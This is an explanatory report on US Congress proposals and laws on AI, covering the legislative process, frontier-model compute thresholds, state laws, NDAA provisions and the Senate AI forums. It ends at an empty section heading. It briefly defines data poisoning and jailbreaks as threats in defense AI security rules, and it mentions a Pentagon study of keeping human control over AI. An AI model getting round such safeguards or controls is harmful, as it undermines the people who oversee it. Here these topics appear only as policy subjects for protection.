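# Proposals in the US Congress for comprehensive and frontier AI legislation

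## What is a federal AI bill, and what must happen for it to become law?

A federal AI bill is a proposal by a member of the US House of Representatives or the Senate for a national law on artificial intelligence. Some of these bills regulate the companies that build AI systems, others regulate the businesses and people who use them, and many only direct a federal agency to conduct a study or train people. Members have introduced dozens in both chambers, as Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but the next president can revoke the order. A statute can bind private companies, impose penalties, and stay in force until Congress changes it.

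As of early December 2026, Congress has passed a few narrow AI statutes but no general one. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list last updated on 3 August, includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. A few other bills had passed one chamber by then. The Senate had passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the House had passed a children's online safety package with rules for chatbots, plus two bills to help small businesses learn to use AI. The bills that would put safety duties on developers of the most powerful models had been introduced but had not advanced further.

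### From draft to statute

Members of Congress often publish a bill first as a discussion draft, so that companies, campaign groups and other members can object early. A draft has no number and no formal standing. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have displaced some state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Seven weeks later they introduced a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

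A member of Congress can introduce a bill without a vote or permission from party leaders. The bill then gets a number, which starts with H.R. in the House and S. in the Senate. Sponsors who want both chambers to work in parallel find a colleague in the other chamber to introduce a matching text, which is why many AI bills have two numbers.

The next step is referral to committee. The FRONTIER Act became H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an entry in a legislation-tracking database, the House referred the bill that day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and also to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, for a period that the Speaker would set later. Each committee considers only the provisions within its jurisdiction. LegiScan lists no later action in committee or on the floor.

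Most bills fail in committee, usually without a vote. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing and schedule a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. In September 2026, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said his committee was working on a possible AI markup but that the question was whether it could get bipartisan agreement (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

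A bill that clears committee still has no date for a vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders control the floor schedule, and a simple majority is normally enough to pass a bill on the floor. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where debate can continue until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. An opposed bill therefore usually needs 60 votes, even though 51 would pass it. Blocking a bill this way is called a filibuster. A few kinds of budget bill are exempt, including the 2025 bill that, as The Fulcrum noted, cancelled money for foreign aid and public broadcasting. A rule about testing AI models would not ordinarily qualify, since the main exemption covers taxing and spending. Democrats won majorities in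 both chambers in November 2026, but they could hold at most 56 seats in the new Senate, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). On those numbers, a contested AI bill would need at least four Republican votes.

Both chambers must then agree on identical text. One chamber can amend the other's bill and send it back, and the amendment can replace the bill's entire content. H.R. 2347 began as a bill to exempt damages for sexual acts or contact from income tax. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Capito, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a substitute amendment that replaced all of that with new rules on energy and environmental permits. The House passed the Senate's version on 1 December 2026, and President Trump signed it two days later (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy*,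 2026; *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform*, 2026). AI provisions can also be added to a bill that began on an unrelated subject.

The bill becomes law if the president signs it. If the president vetoes it, Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but overrides are rare.

### How many bills get through

Well under one introduced bill in a hundred becomes law under its own number. The Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) counts what happened at each stage between 3 January and 31 August 2026:

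| Stage | Began in the House | Began in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Members introduced | 3,265 | 1,804 |
| A committee of that chamber reported | 323 | 150 |
| That chamber passed | 291 | 77 |
| The other chamber passed | 20 | 21 |
| Became public law | 17 | 17 |

The ratios are rough because the rows do not follow one set of bills (a bill introduced in 2025 can pass in 2026), but they still show where bills stop. Committees reported about one bill for every ten introduced. Most House bills that got out of committee passed the House, but very few of those then passed the Senate. The president vetoed no bills in those eight months.

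Counts over longer periods give a similar share. TribLive, citing the tracking site GovTrack, reported 14,273 measures and 79 enactments in the first fourteen and a half months of the current Congress, or about 0.6 percent. Two weeks before the previous Congress ended, the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* reported nearly 19,000 bills and 137 public laws, or about 0.7 percent. These figures understate how much proposed text becomes law, because they don't count bills passed as parts of larger packages. Hundreds of bills passed this way in the previous Congress, according to research in the University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* An AI bill's introduction is therefore little indication that it will pass, but its text can still become law as part of another bill, even if the bill itself never advances.

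### Which committees handle AI

Congress has no standing committee for AI. Several committees have a claim, each through an older subject:

- House Energy and Commerce covers interstate commerce, consumer protection and telecommunications. The House Energy and Commerce Committee describes its jurisdiction as the broadest of any authorizing committee in Congress, meaning any committee that writes policy as opposed to spending bills.
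- House Science, Space, and Technology oversees federal research and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That institute houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models.
- Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation covers much of the ground that those two House committees divide between them.
- The Judiciary committees, one in each chamber, handle lawsuits, copyright, antitrust, criminal law and civil rights.
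- The Armed Services committees, also one in each chamber, handle military AI and write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress passes that defense policy bill every year, so members with unrelated proposals try to attach them to it.

A bill's subject and the agency it puts in charge affect which committees consider it. The official summary of H.R. 9925 refers to frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", which falls under the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the bill would put its new regulator in the Commerce Department. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead have the Energy Department test advanced models, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would give the Department of Homeland Security power to order shutdowns. A bill that covers several subjects may need the cooperation of several committee chairs.

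Two Democratic senators have proposed new congressional committees on AI. Hickenlooper suggested a Senate select committee to work alongside the existing ones. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the new Senate majority, wants a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers and closer oversight by the existing committees, Giella reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026).

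### What happens on 3 January 2027

Each Congress lasts two years, and the 119th ends on 3 January 2027. GovTrack's *Bills and Resolutions in Congress* explains that any bill that has not become law by the end of a Congress expires. That will happen to H.R. 9925 unless Congress enacts it in the remaining four weeks. Its sponsors can introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it would get a new number and have to go through committee.

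Progress in committee does not carry over to the next Congress either. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar got a bill on AI innovation and accountability out of committee in the previous Congress, but it lapsed. In September 2026 they were still working on a successor and had not released its text. From January, Democrats will chair the committees and control the floor schedules in both chambers, and they plan to introduce many new AI and data-center bills, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

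### Frontier models and computing thresholds

Many of the safety bills apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Because "most capable" is too vague for a legal test, several bills use the amount of computation that went into training. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. At 10^15 operations a second, one chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach that total, and ten thousand chips would need about four months. Only a well-funded organization can do this, which is partly why the threshold appeals to legislators who want to leave small developers alone.

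Another advantage of computation is that a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas a model's capabilities aren't fully known until people test it. But computation is only a proxy for capability. As training methods improve, a later model can match an earlier one with less computation and fall below a fixed threshold. A threshold set too low would eventually cover ordinary products. Some bills address this by letting officials change the threshold. H.R. 9925 would let its new regulator update the coverage thresholds, according to Steptoe, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Secretary of Commerce set thresholds by regulation from the start. This keeps the rule current but lets an agency decide whom the law covers.

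A frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model. Bills commonly add a second test based on a developer's revenue or AI spending, and developers above the threshold have heavier duties.

### The state laws, and what preemption would do to them

Three states already regulate frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier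 AI* (July 2026). California's law lets companies design their own risk practices and gives government the means to check them, an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) traces into the other two laws.

Federal bills draw on these laws, and some would displace them. The Constitution ranks federal law above state law, so Congress can override state rules on matters within its power, which is called preemption. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states require more. Many states, for example, have a minimum wage higher than the federal one. A federal ceiling bars states from going further. For example, states may not impose nutrition label requirements that differ from the national ones.

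Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. If the federal rule were a floor, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour deadline. A ceiling would override that deadline and give developers nationwide 15 days.

Actual clauses often don't fit either model exactly. The 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act, which concerns digital copies of people's voices and faces, would displace state laws on such copies but preserve legal claims that existed on 2 January 2025. The AI AGENT Act would override only state laws inconsistent with it. The strength of the federal rule matters as much as how much state law the clause displaces. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, has said she opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak.

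### The main kinds of proposal

Most of the larger AI bills take one or more of these approaches:

- Approval before release. The government would have to agree before a company could put certain models on the market. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, comes at this indirectly. It would halt the building of AI data centers until Congress passes a law that, among other things, makes federal officials review and approve AI products before release.
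- Audits and testing. A company could release a model without a permit, but outsiders would examine the model or the company's safety practices. H.R. 9925 relies largely on private auditors, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill relies on a government testing program.
- Liability. The AI LEAD Act would let people and businesses sue over harm from AI systems. The RISE Act pulls the other way, giving some developers immunity from civil suits if they meet set conditions.
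- Rules against discrimination. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act targets bias in algorithms and includes a private right of action, so that people could go to court themselves without waiting for an official to act.
- Disclosure. The AI Labeling Act would require labels on AI-generated content, and the CLEAR Act would make companies notify the Register of Copyrights when they train generative models on copyrighted work.
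- Light-touch national standards. These would ask relatively little of developers, often in rules that industry helps to write, and would usually replace stricter state laws. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, has suggested that companies first work out how to regulate themselves and that Congress then put some of the result into law.

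## What AI laws has Congress already passed?

Most of the AI law Congress has enacted directs federal agencies or funds research. The main exception is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which puts duties on private platforms. It concerns sexual images, though, and places no safety requirements on AI model developers.

### Laws for agencies and researchers

Two AI statutes became law within a week of each other. President Trump signed the first, the AI in Government Act, on 27 December 2020 as part of a large spending package. It set up a center in the General Services Administration to help agencies adopt AI and gave the White House budget office 270 days to issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use the technology. Each agency then had to publish a plan for following the guidance. The budget office finished the guidance in March 2024, about two and a half years late, and the act had no penalty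 for missing the deadline.

The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the defense policy bill for fiscal 2021, which Congress passed over Trump's veto. It created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and an outside committee to advise it. It also authorized about $4.8 billion over five years for AI work at the National Science Foundation, although Congress has to appropriate the money separately. The act required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a framework for managing AI risks. The institute published the framework, which is voluntary for companies, in January 2023.

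Congress passed two more laws for agencies in 2022. The AI Training Act requires the Office of Management and Budget to offer training on AI's abilities and risks to the federal employees who buy and manage technology. The Advancing American AI Act, part of the fiscal 2023 defense bill, requires most civilian agencies to keep an inventory of their uses of AI. An executive order had already required inventories, but a later president could have revoked it. The public inventories for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses.

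### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Maria Elvira Salazar, both Republicans, were the bill's lead sponsors, according to Steptoe. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, backed it from the start. The Senate passed it without objection, the House passed it by 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The act's first part makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without that person's consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning images made or altered with AI or other software and that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones.

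If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove not only a lack of consent but also that the publisher intended or caused harm, that the person had not voluntarily exposed the same thing in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. For a real image, they must also prove that the publisher knew or should have known that the person expected privacy when the image was made or obtained. If the image shows a minor, prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

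The second part applies to companies that run websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' content, but not to email services or internet providers. A victim, or someone acting for the victim, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, states in good faith that the victim did not consent to its publication, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek civil penalties from platforms that fail to do so, but victims cannot sue a platform under the act.

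The criminal part took effect immediately, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up their removal process. That deadline was one of the larger changes in federal AI law in 2026. Steptoe's list shows no new AI statute that year up to 3 August.

Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that the 48-hour rule would lead platforms to delete lawful material. The act does give platforms an incentive to err toward removal, because they risk a penalty for wrongly leaving an image up but are immune from liability for removing a lawful one in good faith. It also gives the person who posted the image no formal way to contest a removal. Supporters answered that a slower process would do little for victims, because copies spread within hours.

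The act is a limited precedent for regulating AI developers. A company whose model produced a forged image has no duty under the removal rule unless it also runs a platform that hosts users' content. The act also punishes conduct that almost no one in Congress defends, and it requires platforms to remove content after a complaint, which many already did for copyright.

### Why the defense bill carries AI law

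Congress passed two of the four agency laws from 2020 and 2022 as part of the NDAA, the annual defense policy bill. Each NDAA is named for the fiscal year it covers, so Congress wrote the fiscal 2026 act during 2025.

The NDAA attracts other legislation first of all because Congress has enacted one every year for more than six decades. Presidents vetoed versions for six fiscal years between 1979 and 2021, but a defense authorization still became law each time. A member whose AI bill is stuck in committee therefore knows that at least one large bill will probably reach the president before the year ends.

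The bill can also include provisions that have little to do with defense. The Senate's rules usually allow unrelated amendments. The House's rules are stricter, but its leaders can waive them. The fiscal 2026 act provided survivor benefits for firefighters who die of job-related cancers, as Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025) reports. Its Division F was the entire annual authorization for the intelligence agencies, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*.

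Much of the bargaining over the NDAA takes place in private. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) describes how the last one passed. The full Senate Armed Services Committee and six of its seven subcommittees wrote their version in closed meetings. The House and Senate then passed different bills, and the leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated a compromise without a formal conference committee. They released it on 8 December 2025 as an amendment to an unrelated Senate bill. The House approved it two days later by 312 to 112, the Senate accepted it unchanged on 17 December by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it the next day.

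By then, a member who disliked one AI clause had to accept it or vote against the whole defense bill. This helps small provisions that no party leader opposes. It helps contested ones much less, since negotiators can drop them without a recorded vote and by custom consult the committees with jurisdiction over the subject. An attempt to add preemption of state AI laws to the fiscal 2026 act failed at this stage. Lobbying also continues during the private talks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) takes some credit for keeping a clause on testing military AI in the final text.

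### One clause from bill to law

On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Armed Services Committee, introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The bill defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

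Congress enacted the committee proposal in Rounds's bill as part of the defense act, in section 1535. LegiPlex's bill-tracking entry, *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025), lists the Senate's defense bill as the companion to Rounds's bill. The Senate passed the defense bill on 9 October. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the negotiators' compromise in December included the committee under a new name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

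The membership and deadlines hardly changed. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which the Pentagon had to establish by 1 April 2026. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public, and its mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

But the committee's job did change between Rounds's proposal and the enacted text, which appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Rounds had asked for a strategy to adopt AGI, including new ways to pay for it such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees. The final version dropped those financing ideas. It added a duty to write policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, and it requires the committee to study how commanders would keep control of AI and override it. Rounds's "ethical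 and policy guardrails" became guardrails that preserve appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical". The committee must also meet at least every three months.

The enacted text still uses the term AGI but no longer defines it, as Lawfare also noted. This matters less than it would in a law regulating companies, such as a licensing rule, which would have to define its central term. The committee can study advanced systems without deciding which ones count as AGI.

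### What else the fiscal 2026 act requires

The steering committee is one of about a dozen AI provisions in the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes them by section:

- Sections 1512 and 1513 require a security policy for all AI used in the Defense Department, along with security requirements for the AI it buys. The policy must cover threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards.
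- Section 1532 bars the department from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and certain other suppliers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. Section 6604 requires intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.
- Section 1533 creates a team to set standards for testing and buying AI models across the department. It must assess major systems by 2028 and disband by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).
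- Section 1534 creates a task force on AI sandboxes, isolated computing environments in which staff can experiment with AI.
- Section 6601 has the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

These provisions affect private companies mainly as suppliers. A developer may have to meet the Pentagon's security requirements to sell to it, but not to sell to consumers. The requirements could still influence the wider industry, since a company may find it easier to build one secure product for all customers than separate versions. This depends on how strict the contract terms are, which the act mostly leaves to the department.

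The provisions also depend on staff to carry them out. In 2022 the Pentagon assigned one of its offices to oversee responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, citing a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress.

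### The fiscal 2027 bill

The next defense bill has met more opposition. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) covers its progress through late July. The House committee approved its version 44 to 12, compared with 55 to 2 a year earlier, and the Senate committee approved its version 18 to 9, compared with 26 to 1. On 30 June the full House rejected the first proposed terms of debate. Leaders then proposed new terms that allowed 320 amendments and added an unrelated voter-eligibility bill, and the House passed the package 216 to 212 on 22 July. A motion to begin work on the Senate's version got 50 of the 60 votes it needed on 14 July.

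The AI clauses were not the main source of this trouble. A House Armed Services Committee draft included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department, and also a framework for deploying new models quickly. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* on a more ambitious proposal that would have affected the industry directly. Chip export controls are also in dispute. The Center for American Progress called for limits on the military's own AI systems in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

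In mid-November, Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel from the fiscal 2027 NDAA, according to Ioanes (2026), in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*. The delay alone does not mean the bill will fail. Since fiscal 1977, the NDAA has become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year. The fiscal 2026 act took 78 days, which this year would mean 18 December, and the fiscal 2021 act became law two days before that Congress ended. Congress must pass the fiscal 2027 bill before the current term ends on 3 January.

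### Commissions that draft laws

Congress has also used the NDAA to create temporary commissions that recommend laws. Section 1051 of the fiscal 2019 act established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Members of Congress appointed 12 of its 15 commissioners, and the Defense and Commerce secretaries appointed the other three. None of the commissioners was a serving member of Congress. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair.

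The commission published a final report of more than 700 pages in March 2021. It warned that the United States was not prepared to compete with China in AI or defend itself against AI-enabled threats, and it urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. An appendix contained draft legislation.

How many of its recommendations Congress enacted depends on what one counts. A single recommendation could be a new agency or a change in one official's reporting line, and Congress often enacted a reduced version. Six of the largest proposals fared as follows:

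| The commission's proposal | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| About $35 billion to support chip manufacturing in the United States | Provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 |
| A national resource giving researchers computing power and data | Created a task force to plan it, but did not establish it permanently |
| An independent National Technology Foundation | Authorized a technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation |
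| Non-defense AI research funding of $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026 | Provided far less |
| A White House technology council led by the vice president | Did not enact it |
| A Digital Service Academy to train civilian technologists | Did not enact it |

By that count, Congress enacted one proposal at roughly the recommended scale, two in part, and none of the other three. The proposal enacted at scale also had many other supporters, including chip companies and members worried about relying on Taiwan. The commission had more success with small defense provisions. It sent Congress recommendations throughout 2020, before its final report, and the fiscal 2021 NDAA adopted several, including authority for a Pentagon steering committee on emerging technology. Section 1535 uses a similar mechanism.

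The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same fiscal 2019 act, had a stronger record. Four of its members were serving legislators, three of whom sat on an armed services committee. It published its report with draft bill text in March 2020, and about 25 of its recommendations became law in the next NDAA, including one for a new National Cyber Director in the White House. The legislators could introduce the text themselves, argue for it in committee, and learn early which colleagues objected. The draft text also helped because committee staff could edit it instead of having to write legislation from general recommendations during a few busy weeks.

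This comparison is based on very few commissions, and the one on cybersecurity had a narrower subject and made fewer expensive requests. Still, Congress followed the Solarium model when it created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in the fiscal 2022 NDAA. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chaired it, and three other sitting members of Congress served on it. The commission issued 49 recommendations in April 2025, and Congress included several of the defense recommendations in the NDAA it passed that December.

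In June 2023, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties proposed a broader commission. Their National AI Commission Act would have created a 20-member body, with each party choosing half, to review how the government regulates AI and recommend a regulatory structure. The commissioners were to come from computer science, civil society, industry and labor, and government, with no seats reserved for members of Congress. They would have delivered an interim report after six months and a final report six months later. The bill was not attached to a defense bill and lapsed at the end of that Congress.

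## What came of the Senate forums and the House task force?

The Senate forums and the House task force each produced a long list of recommendations, very few of which Congress has enacted. Both groups sought agreement between the parties before anyone drafted a large bill. The Senate effort began in June 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, announced a new way of preparing AI legislation.

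### Schumer's framework

Schumer presented the plan at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The full speech is in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability.

Schumer used "security" to mean protection against foreign adversaries and criminals, and also for workers whose jobs AI might replace. Accountability covered harm to children, bias in hiring, and payment for artists and inventors. The foundations were democratic institutions, especially elections. Explainability meant that users should be able to learn in simple terms why a system gave an answer, although Schumer did not want to force companies to reveal their intellectual property.

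The framework was a list of subjects, with no bill text. Schumer called innovation the "north star" and argued that safeguards would help it, because people would not accept AI they thought unsafe. Both industry and its critics could accept that argument, but it did not address the harder cases where innovation and safety conflict, such as when a safety test delays a profitable model.

Schumer also thought ordinary hearings, in which each senator asks questions for five minutes, were too slow for AI. He proposed putting experts with opposing views in one room and having senators listen.

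### Nine private meetings

Schumer hosted nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 150 experts took part. Attendees at the first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, OpenAI's Sam Altman, union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers.

The hosts invited all 100 senators but kept out the public and the press. Each guest at the first forum had three minutes to speak (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). More than 65 senators came, and none could ask questions (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). Later forums were more like conversations. At the eighth, Schumer gave each of the 17 guests up to 30 seconds to estimate the probability that advanced AI would end in disaster.

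Senators' interest seems to have faded. Only two besides the hosts attended any part of the eighth forum, by Miller's count, and five attended part of the ninth. Schumer later said that over 70 senators had attended at least one forum, so probably few who missed the first went to any of the other eight.

The hosts summarized the discussions in an appendix to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024). The main points of agreement, or of wide support, were these:

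| Date in 2023 | Subject | Common ground |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | Government should support AI innovation and set guardrails |
| 24 October | Innovation | Federal AI research funding should rise to at least $32 billion a year by fiscal 2026 |
| 1 November | Workforce | Employers should start training staff to use AI |
| 1 November | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | Developers should be open about these systems and consult widely |
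| 8 November | Elections | AI could have a significant effect on democratic institutions |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | The subject needs more study |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | The United States will have a key role in applying copyright law to AI |
| 6 December | Long-term risks | Risk assessment needs more research and standard baselines |
| 6 December | National security | The country must stay ahead of its adversaries in AI |

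Most of these points are too general to turn into a bill. The exception is the spending target, which would not have required anything of the companies that attended the forums.

The guests disagreed about what the government should require. At the first forum, every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI. But Schumer said afterwards that they had reached no consensus on licensing or testing, according to Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023). Microsoft had endorsed licensing, but IBM's chief executive opposed it, and IBM preferred rules for particular risky uses. A person in the room told Jalonick and O'Brien that independent assessment of AI systems appeared to have broad support.

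Guests at the eighth forum had a deeper disagreement, about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe at all. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the guests who put the probability at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Others thought present harms such as discrimination and disinformation deserved more attention. Senators who left without a view on the size of the risk would have had little basis for deciding how much regulation it justified.

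### The roadmap of May 2024

After the last forums, Rounds said the four hosts were considering "five or six" bills but would not say which, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). On 15 May 2024, the four published a 31-page policy roadmap for the Senate's committees. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations in it and welcomed many as long-standing goals of the business lobby.

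The most prominent recommendation was to reach at least $32 billion a year in spending on non-defense AI research and development as soon as possible. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed this target, and Eric Schmidt proposed it again at the first forum. The senators wanted regular appropriations to reach that level and emergency money to fill the gap until they did. Schumer called it a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, which makes it sound more like a single payment.

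The four senators asked committees to work on other subjects including retraining workers, high-skilled immigration, children's safety online, sexual deepfakes, self-driving cars, export controls and a ban on government-style social scoring. They supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and named several existing bills they liked, including the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared computing power and data.

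On the duties of AI developers, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group was much less definite:

- Testing. The senators encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They did not propose to make this mandatory. They asked committees to work out what circumstances would justify requiring an evaluation before release. They did prefer rules based on a model's capabilities, with proxy measures where tests were inadequate.
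- Liability. They noted that it is hard to assign blame when one company builds a model and another puts it into a product. Committees were to consider "whether there is a need" for new or clearer standards.
- Preemption. The roadmap contains nothing on whether federal AI rules should displace state ones. Even the passage on a national privacy law leaves this out, although preemption had long divided the parties on privacy.

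This vagueness was partly deliberate. Two Democrats and two Republicans had to agree on every sentence, and they wanted the committees to write the legislation. But the committees already had the power to consider all these questions, and asking them to do so didn't give their chairs any bill text to mark up or compromise to defend.

### The dispute over closed doors

Some senators objected to the format from the beginning. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that senators could not ask questions. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Commerce Committee, also questioned whether the meeting should be closed but called it helpful and historic.

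Critics argued that the guest lists favored companies. Miller estimated that about 60 percent of the first forum's guests were public figures from well-known technology companies. Of the 21 guests at the ninth forum, two came from civil liberties groups and one from a union. Other sessions were more balanced, and 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums came from unions.

The roadmap made the criticism sharper. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected responses from civil society, almost all of them negative. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who led the research group AI Now, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted momentum for regulation. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and a guest at the second forum, said the closed process had left out corporate accountability and the protection of rights.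 IBM's chief executive, however, praised the roadmap.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) renewed the complaint on 30 November in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, as Senate Democrats were debating who should lead their new majority. Their organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings. They argue that secrecy contributed to the failure of AI bills, because neither the press nor the public learned enough about the proposals or why they were needed.

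Schumer defended the forums as balanced and said that committees remained in charge of legislation. The organizers also thought experts would challenge one another more candidly in private. They published the guests' written statements, including a set that Schumer's office released as *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Those statements show what each guest wanted, but not how executives answered challenges.

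Three Senate panels held public AI hearings in the week of the first forum, including a Judiciary subcommittee working on Hawley's licensing proposal, so the charge that the forums replaced hearings is weak if taken literally. The claim that secrecy helped defeat the bills is harder to assess. The Senate Rules Committee marked up three bills on AI in elections on the day the roadmap came out, and none became law. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations. An open committee process was evidently not enough to pass those bills, though the forums may still have taken time and public attention that other bills needed.

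### The House task force

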